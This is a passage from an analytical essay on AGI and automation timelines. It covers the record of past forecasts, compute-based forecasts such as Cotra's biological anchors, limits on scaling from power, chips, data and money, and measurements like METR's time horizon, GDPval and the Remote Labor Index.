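| Musk, August 2025 | Agreed that AI and robots will replace all jobs | 2030 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind), August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | 2030 to 2035 | Open |

Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a hostile scorecard from a small website, marks the first two as failures, and both did miss their deadlines. Amodei's claim about code later came true at his own company. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* quotes Anthropic's figure that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code it merged as of November 2026. That is up to twenty months after he made the claim, slightly outside Todd's range. The figure also covers only Anthropic, which has a strong incentive to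 use its own product, and Amodei had not limited his claim to Anthropic.

Musk fits the rule much worse. According to Intelligibberish, he has predicted for several years running that AGI would arrive within the next year. A forecast that is pushed back every year doesn't help predict when AGI will arrive. Altman's success is also weak evidence, since a chief executive largely decides when his company releases a product.

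Todd's verdict on the leaders therefore rests on few cases, mostly about software and near-term capability. The claims that matter most for 2050 are about all jobs, or almost all abilities, and the earliest deadline among them is the end of 2027. It would be rash to apply "six months means eighteen", a rule that fits progress in coding, to those claims. For example, it would stretch Musk's five years for the replacement of all jobs to as many as fifteen, or until 2040.

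### Correcting the long-range dates

If forecasters have been too slow on benchmarks, their AGI dates should move earlier only to the extent that the remaining progress resembles progress on benchmarks. Suppose the waits they predicted for benchmarks were about twice as long as the actual waits. LEAP's conditional median of 2050 was 24 years away, so halving the whole wait gives 2038. If only eight of those years were for benchmark-like progress, and the other sixteen were for abilities that improve more slowly, halving the eight gives 2046.

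The smaller correction seems easier to defend for now. AI companies have made their fastest gains in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and the system can practise indefinitely. Medicine and materials science have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, and much office work has no agreed right answer. But forecasters in 2022 could have given similar reasons for expecting olympiad problems, which require full written proofs, to take until the 2030s.

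Adjusting LEAP's forecasts for the surprises of 2025 also risks counting them twice, because the panel's members already knew about them when they answered in the spring of 2026. They did not yet know about that autumn's results in mathematics. They don't seem to have changed their minds much. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, first in mid-2025 and again nine months later. The experts' average rose by 0.20 of a point and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and 74% of the group stayed within one point of their earlier answer. Such small changes could reflect steadiness or a failure to learn, and the scores so far suggest at least some failure to learn.

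A table of the misses makes it look as if forecasters made more separate mistakes than they did. Forecasts for FrontierMath, contest programming and time horizons all depended on whether the faster pace of 2024 would last, so one wrong guess about that could spoil all of them. Todd says he had corrected his guess by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved. If other forecasters do the same, their next forecasts could as easily be too high as too low, especially if progress slows.

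The accurate forecasts about GDP and employment also deserve less weight, because anyone who assumed that the economy would carry on as before would have got them right without any view about AI. That assumption nearly always works over two years, but the dispute is about whether it will hold over 24. Economists who expect 55% participation in 2050 even after rapid progress are relying on how earlier technologies spread, and none of their forecasts that have come due involved machines that can do most of what people do. Their forecasts for 2030 will be a somewhat better test, although by then firms will have had only a few years to reorganise around systems like those of 2026.

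## Forecasts from computing power

Survey respondents and panellists mostly base their dates on a general impression of AI. Other forecasters start from something measurable, the compute used to train the largest models. They estimate how much compute human-level AI would need and how fast the available amount is growing, then work out when there will be enough. Almost all of these forecasts are about cognitive work, because a bigger training run doesn't by itself produce a capable robot.

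### From a scaling law to a date

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, called a token, which is usually a word or part of one. Its "loss" measures how badly it predicts, so a lower loss is better. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss from the size of the run. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and arrived at

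L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The compute for a run is roughly 6 × N × D.

DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of 1.94. With ten times the parameters and ten times the text, and so a hundred times the compute, the loss falls to 1.81. The removable part has roughly halved, from 0.25 to 0.12. (Other researchers who refitted the same data got somewhat different constants.)

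A company can therefore predict the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it. But the formula doesn't predict what a model with a loss of 1.81 will be able to do. A forecaster has to add a second step, from loss to abilities, and no comparably reliable law exists for that step. The prediction also depends on the developer using the same method and having enough text of the same kind.

Anyone willing to name a sufficient amount of compute can get a date from

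years to wait = log(required compute / present compute) / log(yearly growth factor).

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. If 10³⁰ FLOP were enough for human-level AI, training compute would have to grow 2,000-fold. That would take less than five years if compute grew fivefold a year, and about 23 years if it grew 1.4-fold a year. If the requirement were ten times higher, reaching it would take another 17 months at the faster rate and almost seven more years at the slower one.

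### What makes training compute grow

Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Developers have used more chips at once, run them for longer, and bought chips that do more per dollar. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives 5.2-fold growth in compute, close to the measured rate.

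Training costs are rising partly because runs are getting longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year, so additional chips account for the remaining factor of roughly 2.5. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain.

| Source of growth | Yearly factor | What could end it |
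|---|---|---|
| Spending on more chips | About 2.5 | Shortage of money, chips or power |
| Longer training runs | 1.4 | Runs reaching about nine months, around 2027 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 | Physical limits, or less research by chip makers |
| *Training compute* | *About 5* | |
| Better algorithms | About 3 | Unknown |
| *Effective compute* | *About 15* | |

The nine-month limit comes from a trade-off between training time and newer technology. A company that wants the best model by a certain date can train for longer by starting earlier, but it must then use older chips and methods. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of e^g each year, a run lasting L years yields effective compute in proportion to L × e^(−gL), which is greatest when L = 1/g. With the table's factors of 1.49 and 3, g is about 1.5 and the best length is eight months, close to Epoch AI's figure.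 Developers could respond by using more chips at once, so compute growth need not slow as soon as runs stop getting longer.

The estimate for algorithms is the least certain in the table because the measured rate depends heavily on the task researchers use. Growth in training compute also doesn't explain every change in the pace of progress. METR estimated in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

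### A worked example to 2050

Suppose the compute used in the largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 and grows fourfold a year, slightly slower than the recent trend. It would reach about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. This assumption is generous. In a 2025 Epoch AI podcast, Sevilla and Edelman expected the largest run at the end of the decade to use about 10²⁹ FLOP, a fifth as much, because they thought growth would slow to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year.

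If spending stops growing in 2030 and training runs don't get longer, but chips keep improving 1.4-fold a year, training compute will grow about 840-fold over the next twenty years. The largest run in 2050 would then use about 4 × 10³² FLOP. The gain in effective compute also depends on algorithms, so the table shows it for three rates of algorithmic progress after 2030.

| Period | Gain from compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Total from algorithms | Gain in effective compute |
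|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 to 2030 | 1,024 | 3 | 243 | 250,000 |
| 2030 to 2050, slow algorithms | 840 | 1.3 | 190 | 160,000 |
| 2030 to 2050, medium algorithms | 840 | 1.5 | 3,300 | 2.8 million |
| 2030 to 2050, fast algorithms | 840 | 3 | 3.5 billion | 2.9 trillion |

The last row is hard to believe because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need compute, and compute in this example barely grows by earlier standards. But even if algorithms improve slowly, effective compute grows by nearly as large a factor in the twenty years after 2030 as in the five years before.

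The example still doesn't say when human-level AI arrives, because it has no figure for the amount required.

### Estimates based on the brain

The human brain is the one system known to have human-level intelligence, so many forecasters have used it to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need. In 1998 Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's processing. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He expected cheap machines to have that much power in the 2020s. In 1988 he had expected a supercomputer to reach human level by about 2010.

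The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar argument in 2005. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second and predicted human-level AI for 2029.

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods for Open Philanthropy of estimating the computing power needed to match the brain's performance, such as counting the signals that pass between neurons. Most of the estimates fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ was enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

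A single H100, the Nvidia chip that many companies used in 2024, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Moravec was therefore about right that such power would become available in the 2020s, yet no one can make a single H100 do a person's job. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the right software already exists, and he warned that it might be very hard to create. Developers now create such software by training it, which takes vastly more compute than running it.

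### Cotra's biological anchors

In a report she circulated in 2020, Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the compute needed for training. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) recounts that Open Philanthropy had asked her to report on when human-level AI would arrive. She forecast "transformative AI", which is close to remote work automation because she pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research.

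Cotra used six comparisons with biology, which Epoch AI describes. She gave each a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all six were too low.

| Anchor | Compute needed for training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that gets feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after minutes to days | 30% |
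| Long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animal brains have performed since the first neurons | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to calculate. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. Training Grok 4 used about 500 times as much computation. Cotra had already raised her median for this anchor to about 10²⁸ FLOP because she expected machine learning to be far less efficient than a child's learning.

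For the horizon anchors, the formula is

training compute = compute per second of thought × seconds before feedback × number of examples.

Feedback on whether an attempt worked comes within a second when learning to catch a ball but may take years when learning to run a company. If a model needs an hour of experience for each example instead of a second, it needs 3,600 times as much computing power to train. The highest estimate, the evolution anchor, was more than 10⁴⁰ FLOP, most of it from the activity of nematodes, which are tiny worms.

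Cotra combined these anchors with her forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithms. Epoch AI's table of such models lists the result as a median date of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 47% chance by 2050. In 2022 she revised her own forecast to a median of 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2050.

Some of the twelve-year shift in Cotra's forecast, from 2052 to 2040, came from a change in what she was forecasting. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most machine learning research, because faster AI research would soon produce the remaining capabilities. The 2040 date is therefore not a straightforward update of the 2052 date for AI that can do every remote job.

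### Which inputs proved wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's inputs with what happened, using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025. Cotra was close on spending and the price of compute, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She didn't model longer training runs. Her biggest mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by around 30% a year, when Epoch AI estimates that they improve by 200% a year, or threefold.

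Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which measured the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. That requirement had halved every 16 months, or 1.7-fold progress a year. She then lowered the rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow test than on the broad abilities she was forecasting. Later work found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had said in her report that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

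In Alexander's comparison, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. (The second figure is below the 15 in the table above because it uses a lower estimate for training compute.) Over five years, these rates compound to gains of 600-fold and 140,000-fold. Alexander puts the distance from the models of 2020 to AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude, or twelve tenfold increases, which would take 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

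Tom Davidson, who also made the base-rate estimates, extended Cotra's approach in 2023. In his model, AI can do more of the economy's tasks as effective compute grows. His central estimate was that going from 20% of tasks to 100% would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. The last part of that increase happens quickly in the model, because AI that can do some of the research speeds up the rest. Davidson's median for AGI was 2043.

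When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates and his own estimates of current abilities into Davidson's model, he got a date of about 2030. The growth rates alone brought the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change came from his estimate, little more than an educated guess, that the AI of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, that figure implies that full automation needs about ten thousand times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed.

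Alexander says that Cotra's forecast date was about twenty years too late. Since AGI hasn't arrived, he bases this on what informed people now expect. But LEAP's experts still give a median of 2050, even assuming AGI arrives this century. Cotra's growth rates can now be checked against data, but her estimate of the compute required can't be checked yet. Sarma and colleagues find that the central estimates from models of this type now fall in the 2030s, and that the influential models haven't been independently validated.

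Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected this approach to forecasting in 2021. He saw no reason why the compute a brain uses should indicate how much an artificial system needs, and he expected a change in AI methods that a yearly rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. According to Alexander, Yudkowsky added that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. His argument implied earlier dates than Cotra's, but he didn't offer a rival model.

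Alexander replies that progress has been smoother than Yudkowsky expected and that no such change has occurred. The closest candidate is the reasoning model, introduced in 2024, which works through a problem at length before answering and so uses more compute after training. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count. But Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Cotra's model had no input for compute used after training, so Yudkowsky seems to deserve more credit on this point than Alexander gives him.

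Alexander also observes that removing the extreme anchors hardly changes Cotra's answer, since the highest and lowest cancel out. This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to think nematodes are relevant.

Two other critics identified the model's most important weakness, which was how it handled a few important inputs. A blogger called Nostalgebraist argued that the model looked complicated but depended on one or two rough guesses, such as the one for algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that Cotra should have used ranges instead of single values for important inputs, and that this made the model overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

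### Power, chips, data and money

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, if companies were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* later also concluded that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy would probably keep growing exponentially until 2030.

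| Limit | Largest run by 2030, in the 2024 study | Recent position |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ FLOP, using several sites | Largest data centres approach one gigawatt |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP | Computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP | Text is running short; other data may replace it |
| Money | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yearly spending on AI chips and data centres nears $1 trillion |

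**Power.** One gigawatt supplies roughly a million American homes, and developers can build a data centre of that size in about two years. The largest known centre in November 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts for 2027. The need for power has evidently not stopped the build-up so far, though announced plans often fall behind schedule.

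**Chips.** By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. The 2024 study's central estimate was that 100 million could be available for a single training run by 2030. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock will pass 100 million during 2027, but many companies will share it. Supply was already tight in the spring of 2026, when the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year.

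Each further expansion takes longer to arrange. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once and buy tens of thousands in about six months. A very large data centre takes up to three years to build, and a new factory for advanced chips takes four or five. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of delay, and that this would push back the first trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to 2035. Investors also wait longer to learn whether the previous expansion paid off.

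There is little sign of that slowdown in spending so far. OpenAI's spending on compute had been growing about 2.2-fold a year when Epoch AI made the estimate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

**Data.** Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) argues that text will run short sooner than older scaling laws suggested. Many leading models are now sparse: they use only some of their parameters for each token. This saves compute, but the most efficient way to train such a model may take 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. At that ratio, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed held 36 to 40 trillion tokens. A model can train on the same text about five times with little loss, so these datasets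 could supply the equivalent of perhaps 200 trillion. The run of 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the worked example would need about 4,500 trillion.

Developers could train models on video, or have models generate problems whose answers a computer can check. Nesov doubted in 2025 that the second approach would create new abilities. He cited experiments in which a model trained this way beat the original model when each had only a few attempts at a problem, but fell behind when they had more, with the crossover somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts. The training seemed to be making existing abilities more reliable. A few months later, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is some evidence that such training can do more than that in mathematics. Whether it can for work that a computer can't check is still an open question.

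People learn from far less text than any of these models do, so a shortage of text can't be an absolute barrier to human-level ability. But overcoming the shortage may require a new method, and a compute trend can't be used to predict when researchers will find one.

**Money.** Spending on AI chips and data centres is close to 1% of world output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the construction. OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they used only 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

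After that they can grow only as fast as total supply. To keep quadrupling compute each year with chips that improve 1.49-fold a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by 2.7 annually. Spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to almost $20 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of the world's present output. Investors will not provide that much unless AI is making the economy grow much faster by then. Money is therefore the most likely of the four limits to end the present trend.

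### A supply shock in Taiwan

All of these projections assume that chips keep arriving from Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, for Nvidia and most of its competitors. It has started production in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity is still in Taiwan. A Chinese blockade or invasion could cut off the supply within days, and a severe earthquake could interrupt it for months.

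A complete loss of Taiwan's chip output in 2028 could easily hold the world's stock of compute near its existing level into the 2030s. A new chip factory takes four or five years to build in normal conditions, and a war would also disrupt the supply of equipment and skilled engineers. AI would not get worse, because existing data centres would keep running and companies could still use them to train models and improve algorithms.

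A delay of five or even ten years would be serious for a forecast about 2050, but it would leave time to recover. It would do much more damage to a forecast that relies on rapid growth before 2032, because companies might never be able to scale up so quickly again. Governments could respond by spending heavily on their own chip factories, which would shorten the delay.

### Two readings of the slowdown

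Most people who study these trends expect compute growth to slow around 2030 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. They disagree about what this implies for the following twenty years.

The computing power used to train AI may grow much faster in the 2020s than in the decades that follow. Nesov calculates that the largest training systems may grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Once spending levels off, growth comes only from the increase in compute per dollar, which is 1.4-fold a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase takes until 2050. Developers need time to make good use of new hardware, so one reader of his post expects progress to slow visibly only in 2031 or 2032. On this view, if human-level AI hasn't arrived by about then, its chance of arriving in any given year falls.

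Cotra's 2022 forecast follows this pattern, though with later dates. She gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. On these figures, if it hasn't arrived by 2036, the chance that it arrives in the next four years is 15/65, or 23%. If it still hasn't arrived by 2040, the chance for the next ten years is only 10/50, or 20%.

On the other reading, two decades of slower growth still add up to a large increase. Another commenter on Nesov's post thinks he exaggerates the slowdown, because chip factories will keep expanding and Nvidia will have to accept lower profit margins. If compute grows 1.56-fold a year, the second 2,000-fold increase comes in 2045. Nesov replies that lower margins are a one-off saving, worth at most 2.8 years. Even on his figures, developers in 2050 would have about 2,000 times as much compute as in 2028, and 22 more years of research into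 how to use it.

The two readings are compatible, as the worked example shows. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how much effective compute human-level AI needs, and spreads her probability evenly over the next twenty orders of magnitude above the level of 2025. The example adds 5.4 orders of magnitude by 2030 and, with slow algorithms, another 5.2 by 2050. She should therefore give

- 5.4/20, or 27%, to arrival by 2030;
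- 5.2/20, or 26%, to arrival between 2030 and 2050.

The average chance she gives to human-level AI arriving in any one year falls from over 5% before the slowdown to 1.3% after it, as the first reading implies. Yet about half of the 53% chance she gives to its arrival by 2050 comes from the years after the slowdown. If 2030 passes without human-level AI, she can rule out the lowest computing requirements, and her estimate of the chance that it arrives in the next twenty years rises to 5.2/14.6, or 36%.

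The range of twenty orders of magnitude is arbitrary, and a narrower one would make both figures larger. A forecaster who thinks current systems are nearly good enough should also put more weight on the lowest requirements, which would make arrival before 2030 more likely. The comparison between the two periods depends mostly on how much algorithms improve. If they stopped improving in 2030, better chips alone would add only 2.9 orders of magnitude, and the chance of arrival in the next twenty years would fall from 26% to 15%.

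Chips might also improve more slowly. The 1.4-fold yearly improvement has depended on chip makers spending more and more on research, and they may stop increasing that spending if their sales level off. On the other hand, AI that can do research might keep algorithms improving quickly even when companies can no longer afford much more compute.

The calculation also assumes that methods like today's would reach human level with enough compute. If human level requires a new insight, more compute will help researchers look for it by making their experiments cheaper, but they can't predict from the growth rate of compute when they will find it.

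## Tests of AI on human work tasks and what they leave out

Forecasts based on compute require an estimate of how much compute human-level AI would take, and nobody has a reliable one. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing AI systems on the kind of work people are paid for and tracking how quickly the results improve. But they can only test tasks they know how to design and grade, and much of what makes someone worth employing is hard to put into a task.

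### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure, METR's time horizon. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them on self-contained tasks. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. An agent, which is a model that has tools and can take many steps by itself, then tries each task six times.

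METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

log-odds of success = b × log₂(H/T),

where T is the task's length for a person and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, the log-odds are zero and the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail, so H is the 50% horizon. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. If b is 0.6, which roughly fits recent models, the agent has an 80% chance on tasks about a fifth as long as H.

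The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent spends working on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on each two-hour task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

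| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (METR's listing) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The first four values come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee explains that the fourth is so uncertain because Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR could say only that the model's horizon was probably between 5 and 66 hours. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable with that set of tasks. The human times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the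 rest.

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results using a new set that includes much longer tasks. The time horizon for GPT-6 Astra comes from press coverage of that update. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats it from the news site The Information, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra was out of date by December, when the blogger thezvi called GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model in *AI #197* (2026). He found it more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, a combination that a time horizon can't show.

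### From sixteen hours to a working year

The original paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Most later estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, it would need about seven doublings to reach a working year of about 2,000 hours. Those would take 28 months at the faster rate and 49 months at the slower one, so agents would manage half of all year-long tasks by September 2028 or June 2030. If the horizon instead reached a working week in September 2026 and doubled every 3.6 months, the date would be May 2028. For an 80% success rate, the horizon starts at about three hours, and the faster and slower rates give June 2029 and October 2031.

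All these dates fall so far before 2050 that large errors in the measurements would hardly matter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but if horizons double every four months, that would delay the dates by only five months.

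The same proportional increase in the time horizon doesn't always take the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth in the horizon therefore took little improvement in AI, but this doesn't apply to the growth since 2025, which took place above 30 minutes.

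For the kind of task METR tests, the extrapolation is therefore better supported than its critics often suggest. Using it to predict when jobs will be automated also requires assuming that the doubling will continue for several more years, through the slowdown in compute growth that many people expect around 2030, and that the tasks resemble what workers do.

### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR itself rejects the second assumption. The people it times have no background knowledge of the project, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a new contractor's first day than to a day's work by someone three years into the job. Almost all the tasks are in software. They also have clear instructions and results a computer can score, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no agreed score.

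Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, draws on a list of differences between the test tasks and real work that METR published with its first results. In the tests, for example, the agent rarely has to save a scarce resource, its mistakes seldom have lasting consequences, and no other agent competes with it or needs its cooperation. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That goes too far, because an agent that couldn't complete tidy tasks would be unlikely to manage untidy ones. The horizon seems better understood as an upper limit on what an agent can do in a similar job.

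Real performance falls further below the limit in some kinds of work than in others. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen. Horizons grew at similar rates, but those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. At the larger ratio, a five-hour horizon for software would correspond to three minutes for visual computer use. At two doublings a year, visual computer use would take about three years to reach software's present level.

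AI companies have begun to publish results from their own staff's work, which is much messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete a research task unaided.

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

October's best models succeeded half the time at jobs lasting a week on METR's tasks, but failed more than half the time at jobs lasting an afternoon on OpenAI's own tasks. If the typical lengths of OpenAI's tasks were about three and six hours, a logistic curve through the two October figures for them gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes.

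In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also gets 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for impossible tasks and broken tools, and nine minutes for similar data from Google. He calculates that estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of the gap is due to METR's use of newcomers, since someone who knows a project may finish up to ten times sooner, and the rest has to come from the work itself.

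The success rate of OpenAI's agents varied widely by type of research task. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring a training run, 35% at launching one and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. They did better at communication (69%) and analysis (58%) than at building research infrastructure (43%), according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Programming came out worst, which is odd because AI companies have made some of their fastest progress there. Unlike a solution to a benchmark problem, production code has to fit into a large system that other people also change.

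METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its own researchers considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An employer who wanted someone to decide what is worth doing would learn more from these two results than from the working week in the first table.

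Companies improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires quick feedback on each attempt, but it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice. If that is the main reason for the gap, judgement will keep lagging until developers find another way to train it, though it could still improve steadily, as visual computer use has.

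### Three tests on paid work

Outside software, researchers mostly ask people to judge the AI's work. OpenAI released one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed the tasks themselves. Other professionals then compared the human and AI work without knowing which was which. The test has 1,320 tasks that take an expert seven hours on average, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026).

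The second test, a survey by Mertens and colleagues, covers far more kinds of work. They took 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, wrote up to two examples of each, and gave every example to five of 41 language models. Workers with experience of the task then rated how a manager would view the output, giving more than 60,000 ratings in total. On the nine-point scale, 7 means just good enough to use without edits, 8 means as good as an average worker's output, and 9 means better than that.

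The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on 240 complete freelance projects in fields such as animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The projects took the original freelancers about 29 hours on average, though half took less than 12. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

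The three tests can be compared for the summer and autumn of 2025, when all of them used models of about the same generation.

| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | A manager would accept the work without edits | Above 70% on tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| GDPval | A professional rates it at least as good as an expert's | Just under 50% |
| Remote Labor Index | A client would take it in place of the freelancer's work | 2.5% |

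The first result alone would suggest that office jobs will disappear within a few years, while the last alone would suggest that they face no threat. Task length explains little of the difference. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the success rate by only 6.6 percentage points.

The standard of quality explains more. Across all models in the survey, 60% of outputs were at least minimally sufficient, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. Raising the standard from minimally sufficient to better than an average worker's therefore cut the success rate for the same outputs by more than half.

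The choice of tasks probably matters most. Mertens and colleagues kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least a tenth of the time, and their examples had to fit into text. Their survey covers an installer's written reports, for example, but not the installation itself. Installation, maintenance and repair was the easiest job family, at 69%, and law was the hardest, at 49.8%. Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index often end in a video, a 3D model or a set of drawings. To make these, an agent has to operate specialist software and check the result by eye for mistakes. Both depend on visual computer use, for which METR found short time horizons.

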